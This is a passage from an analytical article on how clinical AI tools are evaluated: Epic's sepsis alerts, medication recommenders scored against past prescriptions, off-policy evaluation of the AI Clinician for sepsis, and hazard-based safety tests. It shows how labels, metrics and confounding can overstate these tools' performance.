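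Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan researcher who helped to test the model, described how its label was defined in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The cases came from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. The time of onset was when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. If they missed a case altogether, the label probably missed it too.

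Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They replaced Epic's sepsis label with a definition based on federal surveillance criteria and on diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs. Under this definition, the model's AUROC was 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) while flagging 18% of all patients. Of the flagged patients, 12% had sepsis.

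Epic disputed the findings in a statement, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. The threshold affects the number of false alarms but not the AUROC, though tuning might have helped.

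Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. These were the flagged patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. An alert could have helped them most, but staff would have had to respond to alerts on about 38 patients to find each of them. The other 660 flagged patients with sepsis got timely antibiotics anyway.

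### How suspicion gets into the inputs

Even the 0.63 may have been too high, because it included scores recorded after some doctors had begun to act. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to a chosen moment and moved that moment earlier. Their signs that a clinician suspected sepsis were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and tests for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen.

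| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any order that suggested sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row covers the period when an alert could give a doctor new information. In that period, the model did no better than picking patients at random. Its precision was 5%, and 4.9% of the stays involved sepsis.

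The middle row can overstate a model's usefulness because of the order of events. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The model's inputs include antibiotics, so its score rises. When the patient later meets the formal criteria, the higher score is counted as an early warning. At Michigan, at least one of these orders came before the criteria were met in 85% of sepsis stays, and the median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before. A model that only responded to such orders would appear to predict sepsis, even though a doctor had already suspected it each time.

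Part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 occurred because less information is available earlier in a stay. The median number of laboratory and medication orders on record was 22 at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate this effect from the Epic model's dependence on what clinicians did, Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. As a rough estimate, about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop came from predicting earlier, and the rest from its dependence on clinicians' actions.

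The orders are an imperfect sign of suspicion, because some doctors order a lactate test as a routine precaution, and an alert might still have been useful in those cases. But the result doesn't depend on one type of order. The AUROC was 0.53 when the researchers included only scores from before a blood culture order, and 0.55 when they used only treatment orders as the cut-off.

In reply, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals using the same model had reported that patients had 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Such results could matter more than a poor AUROC, because an alert may help a busy team act on a suspicion it already has. But they do not show that the model finds cases early, and other hospitals' results differ. Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

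### The second version of the Epic model

Epic released a redesigned sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the original's from 0.65 to 0.84.

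The researchers also repeated Kamran's test using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The new version's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For patients it correctly flagged, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the health system. This is good evidence that the new version does much more than respond to orders doctors have already placed.

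The test label still depends on what doctors did. The study used Sepsis-3, an international definition published in 2016 that requires both a suspected infection and organ dysfunction. Records do not show directly whether anyone suspected an infection, so the researchers looked for a body fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. Patients with untreated sepsis, for whom an alert would be most valuable, are therefore labeled as not having it. If the model flags one of them, the result counts as a false alarm, and if it does not, the result counts as correct.

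Live alerts can also produce the sepsis labels used to measure their accuracy. A doctor who sees an alert may order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, and the patient then meets the definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues accept that this may have inflated the accuracy they measured. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after hospitals switched to the new model, which makes a large effect less likely. But the original model was already producing alerts at all four systems, so the earlier rate may have included the same effect.

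Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* by studying the new version while it ran during 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals without showing staff any alerts. The usual method gave an AUROC of 0.86, in line with the other study. This method takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score in the whole stay for everyone else. A doctor at the bedside cannot choose scores that way, because it requires knowing when the sepsis will begin.

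The researchers therefore also scored the predictions as they arrived. For each hour of a stay, they took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. They then simulated the common hospital practice of muting further alerts for eight hours after each one. The AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms had silenced later, correct alerts.

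Wong, Currey and colleagues also analysed individual predictions, testing how well the model predicted whether sepsis would begin within 12 hours. They found higher AUROCs, 0.81 to 0.85 at three health systems and 0.75 at Michigan. All four systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, while the Boston hospitals used the standard version. Differences in method may also explain some of the gap. Tuttle and colleagues calculated performance separately for each hour after admission. In their data, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, and alerts were also most common soon after arrival. An analysis that combines all hours can therefore make a model look better because it gives new arrivals higher scores, even if it cannot tell which of them will develop sepsis.

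### When treatment should begin

All these evaluations measure warnings against the hour when a patient meets a definition or a doctor acts, which may not be the hour when treatment should start. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres. The clinicians read descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases and stated when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

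A model that predicted Sepsis-3 onset perfectly and raised its alert at onset would prompt treatment seven hours later than these clinicians recommended. An alert two hours before onset, the median warning in the Boston study, would still be five hours late, yet a test would count both alerts as correct predictions.

The seven-hour figure comes from only eight cases, and clinicians reading a written case may act sooner than they would on a busy ward. In Michigan's records, the median antibiotic order came less than an hour before the patient met the criteria, although a quarter of the orders came at least 11 hours before. The Michigan study defined sepsis differently, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Both suggest that the gap varies widely between patients, which makes it hard to correct with a single adjustment.

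Some developers have tried shifting the label earlier. The dataset for a 2019 sepsis prediction contest labels patients as positive from six hours before their estimated onset, and *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, published in 2026, still uses that label. The shifted label rewards earlier warnings, which is closer to what clinicians want. But the estimated onset still depends partly on when someone suspected an infection, so if doctors were slow to recognise a case, the shifted label will also be late.

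A better label would record the hour at which an experienced clinician, seeing only the chart up to that point, would have started treatment. Weissman and colleagues recommend predicting outcomes that match bedside decisions in this way. Having clinicians review thousands of charts would be expensive, and they would not always agree.

### Past prescriptions as the right answer

For medication recommenders, the label is a doctor's decision. GAMENet, an influential model from 2019, stored past patients' drug combinations and used them to recommend drugs for new patients. Its successor, SafeDrug, added information about the drugs' molecular structure and a penalty for combinations known to interact. Researchers scored both models by how much their recommendations overlapped with the prescriptions in MIMIC-III.

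The usual measure of harmful combinations is the interaction rate, the share of possible drug pairs on a patient's list that have a known interaction. A patient on 11 drugs, about the average per visit in MIMIC-III, has 55 possible pairs, so that dataset's rate of about 8% means four or five interacting pairs. GAMENet's recommendations had a rate of 8.64%, slightly higher than that of the doctors' prescriptions.

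SafeDrug reduced the interaction rate to 5.89% and also matched the prescriptions better than GAMENet, with a Jaccard index of 0.521 against 0.507. Safety and overlap can therefore improve together when a better model replaces a weaker one. Within a single design, however, one improved as the other worsened. SafeDrug's developers trained versions with different limits on interactions. The loosest had an interaction rate of 7.22% and a Jaccard index of 0.525, while the strictest had 0.73% and 0.420. The strictest version also recommended fewer drugs, 14 per patient instead of 21, so the lower overlap might reflect shorter lists.

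In *From Scores to Safe Sets*, Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) used one model's drug scores to build lists of a fixed length, about 27 drugs on average, under different limits on interactions. As they tightened the limit, the interaction rate fell from 11.8% to 7.5% and the Jaccard index from 0.421 to 0.403. The strictest limit removed an average of 1.36 drugs per patient that doctors had prescribed and added 0.80 others that doctors had also prescribed.

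These results came from a method that chooses the best whole list at once. A simpler method, which removes interacting drugs one at a time, had a Jaccard index of only 0.379 at the strictest limit. A better method can therefore avoid some of the loss. The rest occurs because doctors had prescribed some of the interacting pairs, so a list that leaves out either drug matches the record less well. The score does not show whether the patient has lost a necessary drug or avoided a dangerous one.

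### How a safer prescription scores lower

This affects the choice between recommendations. Suppose a patient's record lists five drugs, including simvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, and clarithromycin, an antibiotic. Together these two can cause severe muscle damage. Suppose also that no other pair interacts and that azithromycin, a related antibiotic that affects simvastatin much less, would treat the infection equally well.

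| Recommendation | Jaccard index | Interacting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same five drugs as the record | 5/5 = 1.00 | 1 of 10 |
| Leaves out clarithromycin | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0 of 6 |
| Replaces clarithromycin with azithromycin | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0 of 10 |

The best recommendation, which replaces the recorded drug with a substitute, gets the lowest score. Leaving the infection untreated scores higher because the metric counts a missing drug as one disagreement with the record and a substitute as two.

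Adding a penalty for interactions doesn't fix the order. FLAME, a language model that Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained List-wise Alignment for Generative Medication Recommendation*, trained to build prescriptions drug by drug, learns from a reward of this kind. In this example the reward comes to

reward = Jaccard index − *α* × interaction rate,

where *α* sets the weight of the penalty. Copying the record earns 1 − 0.1*α*, leaving out clarithromycin earns 0.80, and replacing it earns 0.67. If *α* is below 2, copying the dangerous pair earns the most. If it is above 2, omitting the antibiotic does. No value of *α* puts the substitution first.

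Some researchers compare drug classes instead of exact names, so that a recommender gets credit for an equivalent drug. This removes the unfair penalty on the safer list, but it also hides the difference that makes that list safer. In the standard international classification, clarithromycin and azithromycin belong to the same class at the level that SafeDrug uses, so the substitution and the dangerous original would both score a perfect 1.00. SafeDrug also looks up interactions by class, so its table would flag both lists or neither.

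The rule for matching recommended drugs to the record can matter more than the choice of model. *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* compares its recommender with SafeDrug on 100 hospital stays. Its Jaccard index was only 1.5% higher than SafeDrug's when drugs were matched by exact name, but its F1 score was 57.7% higher when they were matched by class. The researchers caution that these figures are not directly comparable because they use different measures.

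### Are the doctors usually right?

Doctors know things about their patients that the database leaves out, and most prescriptions are reasonable, so a recommender that rarely agrees with doctors is probably bad. Overlap is therefore a sound first check, and a very low score should stop a project. The case for using it to prefer a model with an index of 0.52 to one with 0.50 is weaker, since the difference could come from copying a few more mistakes or from making a few more good choices.

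*HiRef* (2025), which presents another medication recommender, warns that the interaction rate may not reflect real safety, because many of the drug pairs flagged as harmful appear in real prescriptions. Like SafeDrug, it takes its interactions from TWOSIDES, a database that identifies harmful pairs from statistical associations. Agarwal and colleagues say that their version of the interaction list does not account for an interaction's severity, the dose, the timing or the patient's organ function, and that their results do not establish clinical safety.

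Because doctors do prescribe some flagged pairs, HiRef also reports a measure that counts a pair only if it does not appear in the test dataset's prescriptions. This removes many harmless pairs from the count, but it relies on the prescriptions as proof of safety, even though the measure is meant to check them. It also excludes any dangerous pair that a doctor in the dataset prescribed, so the simvastatin and clarithromycin combination would no longer count against a recommender.

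Published prescribing criteria are a more independent check. Besides the Beers criteria, tests of the self-evolving recommender used STOPP/START, a pair of checklists that list drugs to avoid and drugs that patients with certain conditions should receive. The system triggered 58% fewer warnings about unsuitable drugs than an older model and covered 34% more of the recommended ones. The second figure is especially useful because a system cannot improve it by leaving drugs out. But the checklists apply to only some of the choices in a prescription. For the others, the record shows how the patient fared on the drugs the doctor chose, but not how the patient would have fared on different ones.

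## Why records cannot fully score a treatment recommendation

Diagnostic software can be tested by comparing its answers with recorded diagnoses, though these may be wrong. A treatment recommendation is harder to test because the records often do not show what would have happened if the patient had received that treatment. Suppose a doctor gave a patient with sepsis two litres of fluid and the patient died, while a recommender would have advised one litre and a drug to raise blood pressure. Even perfect records could not show whether the patient would have survived with the recommended treatment, because the patient never received it.

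When the recommender and the doctor agree, the record contains the outcome of the recommended treatment, but such a case cannot show whether the recommender improves on the doctor. When they disagree, that outcome is missing, so researchers estimate it from other patients who received the recommended treatment. This works only if those patients were otherwise similar, and doctors usually choose different treatments because their patients differ.

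### Sicker patients receive different treatment

Confounding by indication is the distortion that arises because sicker patients receive different treatment. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a well-known example. Researchers had trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their death rate.

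The prediction was correct for patients who received that care, so it would have scored well in a test on other records from the same hospitals. But a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that made it correct. The researchers noticed the problem because this model learned readable rules. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but nobody could inspect it for similar patterns, and the researchers decided against using it on patients.

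Confounding can also make a good treatment look harmful. In a made-up example, a drug cuts the risk of death by a quarter, and doctors give it mostly to severely ill patients.

| | Received the drug | Died | No drug | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 450 | 135 (30%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Mildly ill | 50 | 3 (6%) | 450 | 36 (8%) |
| All | 500 | 138 (28%) | 500 | 56 (11%) |

The drug helps both groups, yet the overall death rate is about two and a half times as high among patients who received it. A recommender that learned only from the bottom row would advise against the drug.

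An analyst who knows how ill each patient was can compare patients within each row and get the right answer. For this to work in practice, the records would have to contain everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome, including what the doctor noticed at the bedside and never wrote down. No statistical test can confirm that the records are this complete, as Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, so only clinical knowledge can support the claim.

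Developers can also lose information that the records do contain. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the measurements of sepsis patients into 100 groups, assumed everyone in a group was in the same condition, and learned a treatment policy. When they repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices, although the patients and the learning method were the same.

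The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with severe organ failure. Almost all such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Since hardly any had gone untreated, the data contained no bad results from withholding treatment.

### Reweighting the patients who match

Off-policy evaluation means estimating from past records how patients would have fared under a treatment rule that was not followed. One common method, importance weighting, counts the patients whose treatment happened to match the rule and gives each of them extra weight to stand in for the others. For *N* patients, the estimated value of the rule is

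*V* = (1/*N*) × Σ *w*ᵢ*R*ᵢ

where *R*ᵢ is a number for the outcome of patient *i*, such as +100 for survival and −100 for death. The weight *w*ᵢ is a product over all the steps *t* of that patient's treatment:

*w*ᵢ = ∏ *e*(*A*ₜ | *S*ₜ) / *d*(*A*ₜ | *S*ₜ).

Here *S*ₜ is the patient's recorded condition at step *t* and *A*ₜ is the treatment the patient received. The top of the fraction is the probability that the rule would choose that treatment for a patient in that condition, and the bottom is the probability that doctors would.

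For a single decision, doctors might give a drug to 20% of patients in some condition, while the rule would give it to all of them. Each patient who received the drug then has a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, and the others have a weight of zero. The treated fifth represents the whole group, which is fair if doctors chose them for reasons that appear in *S*ₜ. If doctors gave the drug to patients who looked worse in ways that nobody recorded, the weights do not correct for that difference.

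Treatment in intensive care involves many decisions, and the weights from each decision multiply. Suppose a fixed rule agrees with doctors 70% of the time at each of ten steps, regardless of what happened before. The share of patients whose treatment matches the rule at every step is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. Out of 1,000 patients, the estimate would use only about 28, each weighted to represent about 35. If the true death rate under the rule were 20%, an estimate from 28 patients could easily be wrong by 15 percentage points in either direction. A hospital would need about 35,000 patients to have 1,000 who matched.

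Gottesman and colleagues tried to evaluate a learned treatment policy using the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III. They repeatedly divided the data into a training set and a test set of 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of the test patients had received treatment that matched the learned policy at every step. These patients had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for the whole group, which left fewer chances for their treatment to differ from the policy. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

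The basic formula gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. Researchers usually respond by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by *N*, which keeps the estimate within the range but introduces bias. One estimator of this kind gave the highest score to a policy of never giving anyone fluids or blood pressure drugs. The only patients whose treatment matched that policy were those whose doctors had decided they needed neither, and they were less ill than the rest.

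Another approach is to build a model of how patients' conditions change and calculate the value of a policy inside it. This uses every patient, but the result depends on the model being right. Gottesman and colleagues used this approach to estimate the value of their learned policy at about 70. Because they had discounted later rewards, even a policy under which nobody died would have scored only about 50 for stays of average length. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that methods which combine a model with importance weights give steadier estimates but still depend on how many patients carry weight.

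### The AI Clinician

The best-known treatment policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Doctors disagree about how to balance the two, and their practice varies widely.

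The researchers developed the recommender on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps, described each step with 48 variables, and used a clustering program to sort the steps into 750 states. They divided the doses of each of the two treatments into five levels, including no dose, which gave 25 combinations. For each state and combination, they counted how often patients moved to each of the other states, leaving out any transition that occurred fewer than five times. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. An algorithm then found the combination with the highest expected reward in each state.

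The team built 500 versions and used importance weighting to choose the most reliable one. They tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other American hospitals. The estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. The AI Clinician generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in these hospitals received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under its advice.

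The size of this gain is a reason for caution. If one ignores a small discount on later rewards, two points of value correspond to roughly one percentage point of mortality. The gap of 27.6 points would amount to about 14 percentage points, in a dataset where 16.4% of patients died in hospital. If the estimate were right, better doses of two common treatments would have prevented most of the deaths, yet the researchers themselves say that attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

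The test set was large, but few of its patients can have contributed much to the estimate. Patients received close to the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time and close to the recommended amount of fluid 36% of the time. If both treatments matched the recommendations at 36% of steps, the most these figures allow, and each step were independent, only about 3 of the 79,073 patients would have matched through ten steps. The real number was probably higher, because some patients, such as those who need no vasopressor all week, match repeatedly. Such patients are not typical of severe sepsis.

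To avoid discarding patients, the researchers softened the policy for the evaluation so that it chose the recommended combination 99% of the time and spread the other 1% over the remaining 24. Every patient then had some weight. But where doctors were equally likely to choose either of two combinations, one departure from the recommendation still cut a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400.

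The team also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones, and rose as the gap between the two doses widened. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had already shown that this pattern can be misleading. They drew the same graph for their own learned policy, for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. All three showed the lowest mortality where doses matched, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most of the recommended doses were small by comparison, so the patients with large gaps were mainly those who were very ill.

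### The dispute over its score

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, noticed that a policy of giving no drugs had also outscored the doctors in most of the AI Clinician's own development tests. They argued that importance weighting can leave the hardest cases largely out of a policy's score. When a very ill patient dies despite good treatment, the death lowers the doctors' score. It hardly affects the score of a policy that would have treated the patient differently, because that patient is given almost no weight when the policy is scored.

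They also criticised the four-hour steps, because vasopressors act almost at once. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover after treatment within four hours, so the summary of that period may show normal blood pressure together with a vasopressor. A policy could learn from such data to give the drug to patients whose blood pressure is normal.

Jeter and colleagues built their own version with hourly steps to examine individual recommendations, using data from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. Its estimated value was about 40, compared with 15 to 20 for the doctors. Yet it recommended no treatment for one patient during much of a 15-hour period when the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target.

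The developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, replied in March 2019 in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They objected that the example came from a different model, built on a small and unusual group of patients, and that one patient proves nothing about a policy. Both objections are fair. The example shows that a policy can have a high estimated value and still give alarming advice. It doesn't show that the AI Clinician would have given the same advice.

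Komorowski and colleagues explained that the no-drug policy's score reflected only the healthiest patients, because the method discards anyone who received a drug when scoring that policy. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way, since it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This rules out one form of the bias. But by their own explanation, the method scores each policy on a different set of patients, so a policy that recommends treatment can still benefit from being scored on patients who were more likely to do well.

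The team behind the AI Clinician said that it chose only among treatments that doctors had used. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended combination. This restriction protects patients from advice with no precedent, but if only 5% of patients match the recommendation at each step, almost none match it over a whole stay. The team also used its model to simulate 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy and got a death rate of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This is a useful check on the model for treatments that doctors usually gave, but it provides much weaker support for treatments they seldom gave.

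The two sides agreed on the practical conclusion. Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and called for prospective testing, in which researchers follow new patients instead of analyzing old records. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) later used the system as the basis for studying how intensive-care clinicians respond to treatment recommendations. Such research can establish whether clinicians would take the advice, but not whether taking it would help patients.

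### Newer methods and the same difficulty

Researchers have since tried to make better use of data from patients whose treatment did not match the policy's recommendations. Fitted Q-evaluation trains a separate model to predict each patient's eventual outcome if the policy made all the remaining decisions. This model can be trained on every patient's records, but for treatments that similar patients seldom received, the result depends on the model's extrapolation.

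*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) tested this method on 44,894 stroke patients from 20 Korean hospitals. The policy chose among six combinations of anti-clotting drugs, some with a statin. Its reward depended mainly on the patient's disability three months later. Importance weighting was of little use because its effective sample was 0.21% of the patients, or about 94 people. Fitted Q-evaluation found a small advantage for the policy over the doctors, which grew when the reward also penalized early worsening.

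| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| With a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability, with expected prognosis subtracted | +0.0033 | 0.13 |
| Both parts, with expected prognosis subtracted | +0.0025 | 0.29 |

Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability from information available before treatment, then subtracted the prediction from the reward. After this adjustment, the gain in the second row was small enough to be due to chance. With disability at one year as the outcome, it fell from +0.0133 to slightly below zero. The unadjusted result had passed a standard check of how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain it away.

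Subtracting a quantity fixed before treatment lowers the value of two given policies by the same amount, so it should not change the difference between them. The fall in that difference therefore suggests that the evaluation had failed to separate the patients' prognosis from the effect of their treatment. The comparison is imperfect because each reward also produced a somewhat different policy, and the correction may have removed up to about a quarter of any real benefit. But the original gains were already tiny. The smallest change in disability that matters to patients is 0.167 on this scale, about 16 times the largest three-month gain.

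Rhee also compared fitted Q-evaluation with a shortcut that takes a policy's value directly from the model that produced the policy. Across about 450 training runs, the shortcut gave estimates 5 to 131 times as large as fitted Q-evaluation did. The choice of evaluation method can therefore matter more than the choice of policy. Rhee found that the AI Clinician paper and two later studies, one on sepsis and one on heart disease, had not reported fitted Q-evaluation. Their results might hold under that method, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

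The choice of step length is also unresolved, and *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) studies it for sepsis. Shorter steps describe fast-acting drugs better but make importance weighting harder. If ten four-hour steps are split into 40 hourly ones, the policy would have to agree with doctors about 91% of the time at each step, instead of 70%, to keep 28 matching patients in 1,000.

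*SAFER* (Shen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses past prescriptions as the standard, but treats those of patients who survived as reliable and those of patients who died as uncertain. Its recommender withholds advice when its uncertainty score is too high, with a statistical limit on how often it fails to do so. This is a sensible way to use doubtful labels, but some patients survive despite poor treatment and others die despite the best available. The limit applies to the model's uncertainty score, so it does not cap the share of recommendations that would harm a patient.

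### Testing for known dangers

Testers can check a recommender for hazards without knowing how patients would have fared under treatments they did not receive. Clinicians list situations that can lead to harm, and testers count how often the recommender would create them. Past records are needed only to supply realistic patient cases, because the judgment of what is dangerous comes from medical knowledge.

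Jia, Lawton and colleagues at the University of York used this approach as part of a safety case in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2021). They adapted a published sepsis policy that, like the AI Clinician, recommends fluids and vasopressors. A team of two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine learning engineers identified six hazards in giving vasopressors, including delay, a wrong dose and a sudden change of dose. They examined sudden dose changes in detail. A sharp rise can cause dangerously high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm, and a sharp fall can cause blood pressure to collapse.

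The researchers counted a change in vasopressor dose as hazardous if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute between two consecutive steps. In this system, that meant a jump between no vasopressor and the highest dose level. Doctors already regard doses above 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute as high.

| Policy | Patients with a sudden large change, out of 2,160 | Share |
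|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 | 3% |
| Learned policy | 756 | 35% |
| Redesigned policy | 170 | 8% |

Both doses in such a jump can be reasonable for some patients, so a test that scores each recommendation separately would miss the danger. The original policy's inputs did not include the previous dose. Jia and colleagues added the change in dose and penalised large jumps during training, which reduced the number of patients with sudden dose changes by 77.5%. They judged the result close enough to clinical practice, although the redesigned policy still made sudden changes in almost three times as many patients as the clinicians did.

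These percentages do not predict what would happen on a ward. The test used records of patients whose condition at each step reflected the doses their doctors had chosen. If they had received the policy's doses, their condition at the next step would have been different, and the policy might have recommended jumps more or less often. The result is still strong evidence of a fault, because a safe policy should not recommend such jumps for a third of a realistic group of patients.

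In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested the AI Clinician for hazards. Working with several of its developers, they wrote rules for four situations in which too much or too little treatment is likely to be dangerous, and applied them to 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III. Blood pressure here refers to mean arterial pressure, in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

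| Patient's condition | Decision counted as unsafe | Decision points | Clinicians' unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Blood pressure 55 or lower, low central venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Blood pressure 75 or higher, high central venous pressure, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Highest fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

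The AI Clinician made fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors in three of the four situations. In the fourth, where patients had low blood pressure and low central venous pressure, the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions and the AI Clinician made 20,079, about 7% fewer. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision, which reduced the number to 18,929, or 12% fewer than the doctors.

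This is better evidence about safety than an estimated value, because anyone can check the rules and dispute them. It is weaker evidence that the software is safer than doctors. Doctors left very low blood pressure largely untreated in more than half of the recorded cases, and they did so more often when the patient was otherwise less ill. Festor and colleagues accept that some of these decisions were probably deliberate and that some patients were near the end of life. The rule counts all of these decisions as unsafe, so a policy can outscore doctors by treating patients whom doctors had good reason not to treat.

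The gain from retraining may also look larger than it is, because the researchers counted unsafe decisions in the same data they used for training. The rule for very low blood pressure is also easy to satisfy, since even the smallest dose of vasopressor prevents a decision from counting as unsafe. The retrained policy did recommend more low doses, but the count does not distinguish patients who may have needed a low dose from those who may have needed far more.

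Festor and colleagues concluded that the added safety reduced performance only slightly, but this conclusion depends on off-policy evaluation, which estimated a value of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. If the rewards for survival and death were still +100 and −100, these figures would mean that almost nobody would die under the original policy and that about half of the doctors' patients died. In the MIMIC-III data used to develop the AI Clinician, however, 18.9% of patients died within 90 days. The hazard counts remain useful because they do not depend on these estimates.

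A hazard test also covers only the dangers on its list. None of the four rules covers sudden changes of dose, which the York team found in more than ten times as many patients under a learned policy as under clinicians. The AI Clinician may not have this fault, but a good result on the four rules is no evidence either way. Festor and colleagues name other dangers that a finished system would need to avoid, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure.

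The rules also depend on the measurements in the record. Festor and colleagues call central venous pressure a poor proxy for a patient's fluid volume, but used it because the data included no closer measure. If a faulty sensor records a blood pressure of 70 when the true figure is 50, the rule for very low pressure does not apply, and a recommendation to give no treatment passes the test.

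## Faulty inputs and changed conditions of use

An input error is a fault in the patient data that a recommender receives, such as a wrong blood pressure reading. Label errors distort a test score directly because they change the answers testers use to grade the software. Input errors differ because they also occur when clinicians use the software, so a test on equally faulty inputs can fairly estimate its average performance on similar patients. But the score does not show which patients the faults affect, and it stops being a fair estimate once the faults change.

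### Missing, repeated and wrong values

Most possible entries in a clinical record are empty because nobody orders every test for every patient. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) arranged 181 laboratory results and vital signs into hourly values for each patient's first day in intensive care, and more than 90% of the values were missing.

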